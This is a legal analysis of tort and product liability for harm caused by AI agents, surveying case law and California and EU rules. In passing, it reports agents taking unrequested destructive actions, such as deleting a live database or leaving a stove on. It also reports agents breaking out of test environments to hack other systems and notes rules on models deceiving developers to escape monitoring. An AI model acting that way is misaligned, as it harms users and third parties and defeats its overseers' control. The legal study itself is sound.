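Mukherjee and Chang's framework in *Operational Agency* would use technical evidence to trace an AI system's behaviour back to human fault. It relies on three proxies:

- Goal-directedness stands for intent. A court would look at what developers rewarded in training and what examples they used.
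- Prediction stands for foresight. If a system's own logs warned of a harm, its developer could hardly call the harm unforeseeable.
- Safety architecture stands for care. A court would compare the safeguards with feasible alternatives, using the Hand formula.

The court then draws a causal graph in which people, companies and AI systems are points, and arrows show who designed, instructed or launched what. It rates each arrow heavy, moderate or light according to the three proxies. In Mukherjee and Chang's example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches helpers that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. If the developer had put speed above legal compliance, ignored logged warnings and relied on a crude blocklist, its arrow would be heavy and the user's light. If the user had told the agent to get around a competitor's access restrictions, both arrows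 would be heavy.

One case study is an accident in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi's software misclassified the crash as a side collision and the taxi began pulling over, as programmed, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

The care proxy works well here. Waymo's published protocol called for its cars to brake to a full stop after a collision, and Mobileye, another developer, described a similar approach. This is good evidence that Cruise could have used a safer design, but Mobileye's document dates from 2024, so it is not evidence of what was customary at the time of the accident.

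The foresight proxy is weaker. Mukherjee and Chang note that the car's sensors detected the impact, but detecting a crash is different from predicting that pulling over would drag someone. They also rely on Cruise's later recall of 950 vehicles, but that shows what the company knew afterwards. An earlier test or risk assessment that covered a person under the car would be better evidence. A jury might also find the danger obvious without relying on a proxy.

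Mukherjee and Chang do not use the intent proxy in this case. Engineers had programmed the car to pull over, so there was no unspecified sub-goal to explain. The PocketOS deletion is a harder test. The agent's training records might show that its developer rewarded finished coding tasks. That would be evidence of what the developer wanted, but not of why the agent deleted a storage volume, because two agents with the same training can choose different sub-goals.

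The foresight proxy could also be too broad. Mukherjee and Chang would count knowledge contained in a model's training data toward foresight, but a model trained on much of the internet has processed descriptions of almost every kind of accident. Logged warnings are more specific, though one warning among thousands of false alarms would be weak evidence of foresight.

The graph can help a jury see who influenced what, but it does not show how to divide the damages. Two heavy arrows could mean an equal split or a very different one. Mukherjee and Chang's framework also does not cover proof that a choice actually caused the harm. The most useful part of the framework is the care proxy, which is close to ordinary proof of breach.

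All three proxies depend on honest records. Cruise paid $112,500 in California for incomplete disclosures and $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency for failing to report the dragging fully. It also admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay another $500,000. A private claimant has fewer ways than those authorities to discover that records are incomplete.

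### Can the accident itself be evidence?

A claimant who can't find out what went wrong may rely on *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window and hit a man in the street. He could not say what anyone had done wrong, but the court held that barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless. Section 17 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts lets a jury infer negligence when an accident is of a type that ordinarily happens because people in the defendant's position were negligent.

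AI agents fit this rule awkwardly because they sometimes make mistakes even when everyone has been careful. An accident can be rare without being good evidence of carelessness. Suppose 900 careful companies and 100 careless ones use an agent for a year, and the chance of losing a live database is 1% for a careful company and 5% for a careless one. On average, nine careful companies and five careless ones will lose a database, so a company that loses one was probably careful.

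The result changes if a safeguard, such as a delay on deletions, cuts the careful companies' chance of losing a database to 0.1%. On average, fewer than one of them will then lose a database each year, compared with five careless companies. Carelessness will cause about 85% of the losses, so a jury could reasonably infer it from a loss. The rule therefore works best for accidents that ordinary software can reliably prevent, whatever the model tries to do. It works badly for errors such as a wrong answer or a poor choice of hotel, which careful companies' agents will also make.

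The claimant must also link the negligence to a particular defendant, and many courts ask whether that defendant had exclusive control of the cause of the harm. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. The California Supreme Court let him rely on the rule against all the doctors and nurses in charge of him, because he had been unconscious and they could explain what happened. The shopkeeper is in a similar position. But courts have been reluctant to extend *Ybarra* far beyond operating theatres, and the developer of a model may know nothing about how a building manager used it.

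A defendant can answer the inference with evidence that it took care. A company with complete logs might show that its approval check was working and that an employee had approved the deletion after seeing a misleading description of it. A company that kept no logs would have much less evidence to offer.

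## What have courts decided about harm from automated systems?

Courts in several countries have heard cases about harm from chatbots, AI summaries, driver-assistance software and trading programs. Only two of the best-known cases, one about an airline's chatbot and one about ChatGPT, produced a decision on whether the defendant had taken reasonable care. The others concerned defective products, contracts or false statements, or ended before a decision on care. No outcome depended on a sub-goal that a system had set for itself.

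### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. While looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website, which replied that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline did not allow claims after travel, and the chatbot's answer included a link to a page with the correct rule. Moffatt paid full fare, asked for a partial refund and did not get it.

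*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation, which makes people liable for careless false statements that others reasonably rely on. He held that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, and that a company must take reasonable care to ensure that what it tells customers is accurate and not misleading, whether the information comes from a static web page or a chatbot.

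Rivers found, with brief reasons, that the airline had not taken reasonable care. Air Canada had not told him what kind of chatbot it used, so he relied on the chatbot's wrong answer and on the airline's failure to explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. That comes close to inferring carelessness from the mistake. The inference is fair when a chatbot is describing its owner's rules, because the owner knows the right answer and can test for it. It would be much weaker for an agent that has to choose its own steps in an open-ended task.

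Moffatt received 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. Negligence law often does not cover purely financial losses like this one, but careless statements are a recognised exception. That exception would not obviously help Sebastian Heyneman, whose loss came from what his agent told someone else.

The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* does not bind other courts. In a message to fellow legal scholars five days after the ruling, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

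### ChatGPT's false accusation

The court in *Walters v. OpenAI* discussed a developer's care more fully. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit he was writing about. The summary falsely stated that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters, who had nothing to do with the case, sued OpenAI for defamation.

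On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, gave summary judgment for OpenAI, deciding the case on the evidence without a trial. One of her several grounds was that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as fact, because he had the real complaint and ChatGPT had warned him that it could make mistakes. Another was that Walters had suffered no damage, as he admitted when OpenAI's lawyers questioned him.

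Cason also held that Walters had not shown negligence, since Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in trying to reduce such errors. Cason also gave weight to OpenAI's efforts in training the model and to its warnings that ChatGPT sometimes invents things.

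A company that leads its industry in precautions can still be negligent, because under *The T.J. Hooper* a whole industry can take too few. But a claimant who argues this has to identify the missing precaution, and Walters did not. Customers who lost a database because a hosting company deleted it immediately would find it much easier to identify one, such as a delay or a confirmation step.

Walters argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it made false statements. Cason rejected this argument because it would amount to strict liability. She was right that a developer is not careless just because its product sometimes makes mistakes. But her reasoning does not refute Ramakrishnan's argument that releasing a product can be negligent if a substantial danger remains after every precaution. The false summary in Walters's case was not such a danger, because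 its only reader had the means to check it.

Walters also had to prove actual malice and could not. Ayres and Balkin would replace that requirement with a reasonable care standard when a program produces the words, but Walters would still have lost because he also failed to prove a lack of reasonable care. The order ended the case in the trial court and does not bind other courts.

### The Character.AI case

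Two days after the *Walters* order, a federal judge in Florida considered a much more serious harm. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, had started using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters, in April 2023. According to the lawsuit, he became dependent on it, withdrew from ordinary life, and died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google for negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices, among other claims.

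In its 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida decided only whether the claims could go ahead. At that stage, a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true.

On the negligence claim, the defendants argued that they owed Setzer no duty. Florida law does not ordinarily require people to prevent someone's suicide unless they have taken that person into custody, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that nobody had physical custody of her son but argued that the company's control over the app was enough. Judge Anne Conway found no authority for that argument, but she allowed the claim on another basis. Florida law also imposes a duty on people whose activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and who are in a position to control that risk. She held that the defendants had created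 such a risk by releasing the app to the public.

The judge did not ask whether anyone could have foreseen what a particular character would write to a particular boy. This is close to the broad approach to duty that Abungu recommends, and it would help people harmed by an agent's unexpected sub-goal get past a motion to dismiss in Florida. But Garcia had also alleged that, before the founders left Google, employees there had raised concerns that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's text. A claimant without such evidence might find it harder to establish foreseeability.

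Conway ruled separately on product liability. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions in the conversations. This distinction is hard to apply to a language model, because training shapes both its manner and what it writes. Conway resolved the difficulty for the time being by reasoning that the alleged design defects were what made the harmful conversations possible.

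The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. She left the question open, so the order is weak authority for the view that such output has no protection.

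Conway kept Google in the case as well. She held that it could be liable as a component maker because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the model and helped integrate it. She also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongs. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrong, not just carelessness in failing to notice it.

These allegations never went to trial. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case in January 2026 after the parties agreed to settle, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. According to Fortune (2026), the companies settled several families' lawsuits together, did not disclose the terms, and did not admit liability in the court filings. The earlier order remains useful on the question of duty, but no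 court decided what reasonable care required of the company or whether a lack of it caused the death.

### Tesla's Autopilot

A jury reached a verdict against Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), he dropped his phone, bent to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

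McGee settled. The claims against Tesla that went to the jury were product liability claims for defective design and failure to warn of the danger. The claimants argued that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and led drivers to overestimate it. According to CBT News, Tesla replied that McGee alone was at fault and that the car was not defective.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Total compensation was about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million.

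The jury had to judge the product and its warnings, so its verdict is not a finding of negligence. But Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, so by awarding them the jury must also have taken a very poor view of the company's own conduct. Although McGee was plainly careless, the jury made the manufacturer pay for a third of the harm. The developer of an AI agent likewise cannot assume that a user's inattention will excuse it, particularly if its product encourages that inattention.

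McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. The dispute was about what Autopilot failed to do and what Tesla had led drivers to expect, and did not involve the system adopting a surprising goal.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict against Tesla, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida and two neighbouring states, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. In July, the Chamber and other business groups filed a brief urging the court to reject a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". If the court does so, developers of AI agents will cite the ruling when a claimant argues that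 they should have included a safeguard competitors do not yet provide.

### Google's AI summaries

In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop with the German word for a scam, which Google's search box suggested. Google's AI Overview, a summary that appears with the search results, began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It also connected two publishing companies with other firms and stated that they lured customers into subscriptions the customers had not knowingly taken out. None of the linked pages made that connection, and the main source was a law firm's article about a different business.

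The publishers asked for an interim injunction, a temporary order to stop the statements. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, granted most of the request on 28 May. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the order.

German law allows an injunction against whoever is responsible for an interference with another's rights, without proof of fault, so the judges did not apply a standard of care. Google relied on earlier decisions under which a search engine is responsible for other people's pages only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The judges replied that the AI overview was Google's own statement, because it answered the question in new words, with its own structure, and included claims that none of the sources contained. They also reasoned that Google had introduced the AI and that only Google could influence its algorithms.

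Google also argued that users know they should check AI answers against the links. The court held that a reader's chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse the person who made it, and noted that the overview did not indicate that it might be unreliable. In Georgia, by contrast, warnings helped OpenAI win. The facts explain much of the difference, because the journalist in *Walters* had the original document, while an ordinary person searching for a publisher has little reason to investigate further.

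The Munich judges went further than Conway on free speech. They accepted that Google could invoke freedom of opinion, but gave that freedom less weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. They treated the overview mainly as part of Google's business.

The ruling would help a claimant in negligence only indirectly. German courts generally award damages for this kind of wrong only if the defendant acted intentionally or negligently, and the publishers did not seek damages. But the judges thought Google could have compared the overview with the pages it was based on, and found it had not done so even after the publishers complained in February. Both points would be relevant to breach. The judges left open whether the duty to check begins only when someone complains.

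*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes German courts as converging. A Hamburg court applied similar reasoning to a chatbot's fabrication, and courts in Frankfurt and Hamm reached comparable results under competition law. Vetrugno's conclusion that companies must now answer for whatever their generative systems tell the public is too confident for now, because the Munich order is provisional and the Hamm decision can be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal the Munich order.

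### A trading program and its programmer

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a Singapore contract law case, the judges disagreed about whose knowledge counts when software acts alone. The same question arises with AI agents.

B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, Quoine failed to make a necessary change to its systems, and the program that kept its market supplied with orders stopped working. With few orders left, the exchange automatically closed out some customers' positions at whatever price was available. B2C2's program sold those customers about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms made completed orders irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

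Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 had known of it. No human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The majority of the Court of Appeal therefore considered the state of mind of the programmer who wrote the software, from the time of programming up to the trades. They asked whether he had known that nobody would accept such an extreme price except by mistake, and whether he had meant to exploit that. He had included the price as a fallback for when the program lacked market data, and the court found that he had neither known nor intended this. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract but lost its claim for breach of trust.

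Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge sitting in Singapore, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong, so Quoine was entitled to reverse them.

The majority's test suits the program in that case, which was deterministic: the same input always produced the same output. The programmer had chosen the price, so his reasons for choosing it were evidence of what the program was for. When an agent sets a sub-goal that nobody specified, a court looking for the programmer's knowledge will usually find none, so the test would favour whoever uses the least predictable software. Lord Mance's test avoids this problem because it is an external standard of the kind Ayres and Balkin recommend, and it applies in the same way whether a person, a fixed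 rule or a language model set the price.

The majority's view is the law in Singapore because the country's highest court decided the case. But it applies to mistakes in contracts and does not require a negligence claimant to prove what a programmer knew.

### A car that had to drive carefully

*Nilsson v. General Motors* (2018) comes closest to treating a machine as the negligent party. In December 2017, Oscar Nilsson was riding a motorcycle in San Francisco behind a Chevrolet Bolt that was driving itself, with a backup driver at the wheel. The Bolt began to change lanes, and Nilsson moved forward. The car then moved back into its lane, where the two collided and Nilsson fell.

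Nilsson sued General Motors for negligence, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently. He did not claim that it had a design defect. In its formal answer, General Motors accepted that the Bolt was required to drive with reasonable care, but denied that the car had failed to do so and blamed Nilsson for moving up before it was safe.

Nilsson's claim treated the car itself as the negligent driver. This helped him because a jury could have judged the lane change as it would judge a human driver's, without expert evidence about the software. General Motors lost little by accepting this approach, since it would have paid in any case and could still argue that the car had driven well. The parties settled in 2018, before any judge had considered whether a car can owe a duty. The pleadings therefore show how a claimant can frame such a case, but they are not authority that the law allows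 it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, by contrast, takes the view that software has no duties to breach.

### Has any court ruled on a self-chosen sub-goal?

*Nilsson* is the closest of these cases to the problem of unspecified sub-goals, because the Bolt's turn back into its lane was an intermediate step that no human chose at the time. But returning to a lane is an ordinary part of driving, and no court ruled on the maneuver. The false statements from Air Canada's chatbot, ChatGPT and Google were wrong answers to questions, so no one had to ask whether the system was pursuing an aim of its own. Garcia's lawsuit might have raised that question at trial, since she alleged that a character had asked her son to stay loyal to it, but her legal arguments concerned the app's design and the companies' decisions.

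No reported ruling up to early December 2026 appears to have decided whether someone was negligent because an AI agent adopted a harmful sub-goal. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) described the question in June as "wide open". Stanciuc's *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026) reported in October that the White House wanted to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, while experts warned that American law might not cover rogue agents. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

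Existing law may have an answer even though no court has ruled on the question. Courts regularly apply the standard of reasonable care to new kinds of accident, and neither Conway's test for duty nor Cason's requirement of evidence of a better precaution depends on how a system arrived at its output. The pending suits against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach may give a court its first chance to apply such tests to agents that chose a harmful course of action themselves.

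## What do the rules now in force say about autonomous behaviour?

Courts have yet to rule on self-chosen sub-goals. Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted by itself. In the European Union, people injured by products first sold after 8 December 2026 will be able to sue the maker of defective software without proving carelessness. Neither rule specifies which precautions a developer must take to meet the standard of reasonable care.

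### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California passed the ban as Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), now section 1714.46 of its Civil Code. As reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, it applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, which includes developers, deployers and users. They may not assert as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The definition of artificial intelligence, as reproduced in Public.law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, covers both heating agents and chatbots, because it includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments.

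Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author, had chatbots in mind. Her *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) refers to cases in which AI coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. Air Canada had already made a version of the now-barred argument about its own chatbot.

Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It is narrow because subsection (c) still allows every other affirmative defence, along with evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence it would still allow, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

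Suppose the burst pipe had flooded a shop in the California mountains. The building manager could not argue in defence that the agent switched off the cable without being told to. But he could argue that a power cut would have frozen the pipe anyway, that nobody could have expected a heating agent to touch the cable, or that the product's maker was at fault for putting the cable under the agent's control. He could also argue that he had taken reasonable care. Subsection (c) does not mention that argument, but he could still make it because the shopkeeper has to prove breach.

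Under the doctrine of superseding cause, a careless person may escape liability if a later, independent and unforeseeable event brings about the harm. A developer might argue that its agent's decision was such an event. Section 1714.46 bars this argument if the developer's only point is that the agent made the decision alone. The jury may still hear the closely related argument that no reasonable developer would have expected this kind of harm, because that is evidence about foreseeability. Defence lawyers will therefore have good reason to recast arguments about autonomy as arguments about foreseeability, and they will do best before judges who describe the harm narrowly.

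The ban may matter more when a jury divides the fault. In California, each defendant pays only its own share of damages for non-economic harm such as pain. If a jury awarded the resident burned in the stove fire $100,000 for pain and could assign 40% of the fault to the agent, the resident would lose $40,000, because the agent owns nothing. But an AI system is not a legal person and probably not an "entity" either, so the jury would have to divide the fault among people and companies.

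The legislature's analysis traces the standard of care to an older provision, section 1714(a), which makes people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". Section 1714.46 does not set a standard of care or treat the agent's acts as the defendant's own. It therefore creates neither vicarious nor strict liability, and a developer that took every reasonable precaution can still win.

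### When software is defective in the European Union

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, however careful they were. Its 1985 predecessor did the same, but the new directive expressly includes software. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that recital 13, part of the directive's explanatory preamble, treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

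Member states must change their own laws to comply with the directive by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The new rules cover only products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December, so an agent already on sale in November generally remains under the old rules. They also exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so they may not cover hobbyist software for running agents.

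Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, other products likely to be connected to it, and the needs of its intended users. They must also consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release.

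An agent that adopts a new sub-goal may not have "learned" anything, because many agents run on models whose weights stay fixed after release. An agent that can save notes or rewrite its own personality file, as the one that attacked Scott Shambaugh could, comes closer to learning. Recital 32 is broader, stating that a manufacturer who designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. Recitals do not bind courts by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles, and this one makes it hard for a developer to argue that unexpected behaviour cannot be a defect.

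Unexpected behaviour alone does not prove a defect either. An agent that books a surprising but suitable hotel is not unsafe. The burned resident would argue that people are entitled to expect a household agent not to leave a stove on while everyone is asleep. That expectation does not depend on why the agent left the stove on or how carefully its developer tested it.

### The defence of undiscoverable defects

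Article 11 gives manufacturers one defence that resembles an argument about foreseeability. They escape liability if they prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered, so a company's own ignorance is not enough. Member states may remove this defence in limited circumstances.

The stove's developer might claim that no test could have revealed that an agent would use a stove to heat a room. The resident could reply that the defect was the missing confirmation step, which any engineer could have noticed. As with foreseeability in negligence, the result depends on how the court describes the defect.

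The relevant knowledge includes anything discoverable while the product remains within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. If researchers published evidence in March that household agents misuse stoves, the developer of an online agent could not defend itself over a fire in June by showing that the risk was unknown the previous December. Manufacturers are usually not liable for defects that appeared after release, but they lose this protection if the defect was caused by software within their control or by the lack of an update needed for safety.

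Under the directive, if a smart-home company builds another company's model into its product, both may be liable for harm, and the injured person can collect the full amount from either. The model's developer is not liable if it proves that the defect was attributable to the smart-home company's design or instructions, such as a decision to connect the model to the stove with no check in between. Neither company can use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person. A court may reduce the award because of the user's own fault, but not because of a third party's.

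### Which losses the directive covers

Under the European Union directive, the injured party must be a natural person, and the harm must be death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, or loss of data not used for professional purposes. The table applies these limits to some of the earlier cases, assuming that the new rules applied and the product was defective.

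| Harm | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Resident burned in the stove fire | Yes | Personal injury |
| Fire destroys the kitchen but hurts nobody | Yes | Private property |
| Agent wipes a user's home folder | Partly | Only data not used for professional purposes |
| Burst pipe ruins the shop's stock | No | Property used exclusively for business |
| PocketOS loses its live database | No | A company's professional data |
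| Agent commits Heyneman to a sponsorship | No | Purely financial loss |

Most of the reported harm from AI agents so far has been financial or has affected businesses. To recover those losses, people and companies still need another kind of claim, such as breach of contract or negligence under national law, which the directive leaves in place.

### Disclosure and presumptions

A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate. Judges can protect trade secrets and can require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which matters when the evidence is a log of several thousand tool calls.

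The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but Article 10 provides several presumptions. A court must presume a defect if any of the following is true:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence it was ordered to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

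Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect. For example, a burn is typical of a stove left on without supervision. In technically complex cases, the court must also presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it despite disclosure. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

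The burned resident might therefore win without learning why the agent turned on the stove. If the company refused to hand over the log, the court would presume a defect. If the company produced the log but nobody could understand it, the resident could rely on the fallback. An American claimant can also demand the log, but generally has to use it to prove that somebody was careless.

The duty to disclose covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a company that routinely erased its logs before the claim may have nothing to disclose. The resident would then have to argue that the missing logs were a source of excessive difficulty, and would still need other evidence that a defect was likely.

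### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. A claimant would have had to prove that the defendant had breached a duty of care meant to prevent the damage, that the breach had probably influenced what the AI system did, and that the system's output had caused the damage. The court would then have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the output. For systems that EU law does not call high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

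The proposal would have addressed one of the hardest steps in a case about an unspecified sub-goal, which is proving causation. A claimant might show that a developer skipped required tests and that its agent then deleted a database, but be unable to show that the tests would have changed the agent's behaviour. The proposal would have made the developer disprove that link. It would also have made evidence about high-risk systems easier to obtain.

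The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew the proposal later that year. Fault claims over AI therefore remain under 27 national legal systems, with different rules on proof. The withdrawal is a limited loss to claimants, because they would still have had to prove breach under the proposal, and it would not have defined reasonable care for an agent.

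### From reasonable care to transparency in California

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, but the bill did not become law. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain acts by a model with limited human oversight.

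The bill also listed considerations for judging that care, including the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with similar developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated its risks. None would have been conclusive. A jury in an ordinary negligence case might hear a similar list. Because the state's attorney general could have sued over an imminent threat to public safety, courts could have used the list to judge a developer before anyone was hurt.

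Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The vetoed text is still a useful model for a legislature that wants to define reasonable care without listing specific steps.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, relies mainly on transparency. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are broadly companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the most computationally demanding models. The framework must cover models used inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days,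 or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

These duties bind covered developers, but the thresholds are high. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A loss of control is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring may also be reportable, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that wiped one company's database would probably not trigger either duty.

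Injured people cannot sue under SB 53. But section 669 of California's Evidence Code lets a court presume negligence if the defendant broke a law, the violation caused the injury, and the law was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from that kind of event. Someone injured in a catastrophe might invoke this presumption if a developer had ignored its published framework. The shopkeeper with the flooded stock could not easily do so, because SB 53 was not written to prevent burst pipes. In smaller cases, the framework is more useful as an internal policy that shows which dangers the developer knew about and which safeguards it considered feasible.

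### The AI Act and tests that escape

The EU's AI Act imposes broader duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that includes the most powerful ones. Under Article 55, providers must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Recital 110 lists unintended problems of control among these risks, so the drafters considered models that act against their developers' wishes. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

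The Commission has begun to examine how these duties apply to agents. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other systems, the Commission asked both companies how they contained and tested their models, according to an October report by The Next Web. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month, which would not in themselves establish that either company broke the law.

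The companies may be able to rely on an exemption for research. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market, and The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the Act therefore does not cover the incidents. This argument would appeal to a developer whose unreleased model misbehaved in an internal test.

There are two replies, and neither is conclusive. The first is that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that hacks another company is acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which does not describe an accidental escape well. The second and better reply is that Article 55 requires providers to manage systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The word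 "development" would have little effect if the exemption covered everything before release. But a company could answer that Article 55 applies only to providers whose models are already on the market. The company's claim to the exemption would be weakest if it had been running further tests on a model it already sold.

The dispute matters for negligence because a breach of safety law can support a civil claim. German law, for example, makes people liable for negligently breaking a statute meant to protect others, and the Product Liability Directive presumes a defect if a product breaks a relevant safety requirement. A court would first have to decide whether Article 55 protects individual victims or only the public as a whole. Even if the exemption applied, it would limit only the AI Act. Ordinary negligence law has no general exemption for research, so a company whose experiment damages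 a neighbour's property can be liable even if it wasn't selling anything.

### Ferguson's view that agents are tools

Stanciuc reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the White House's reliance on lawsuits by telling Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build. Eastland (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents settle how careful AI companies must be. Several bills before Congress would change the rules.

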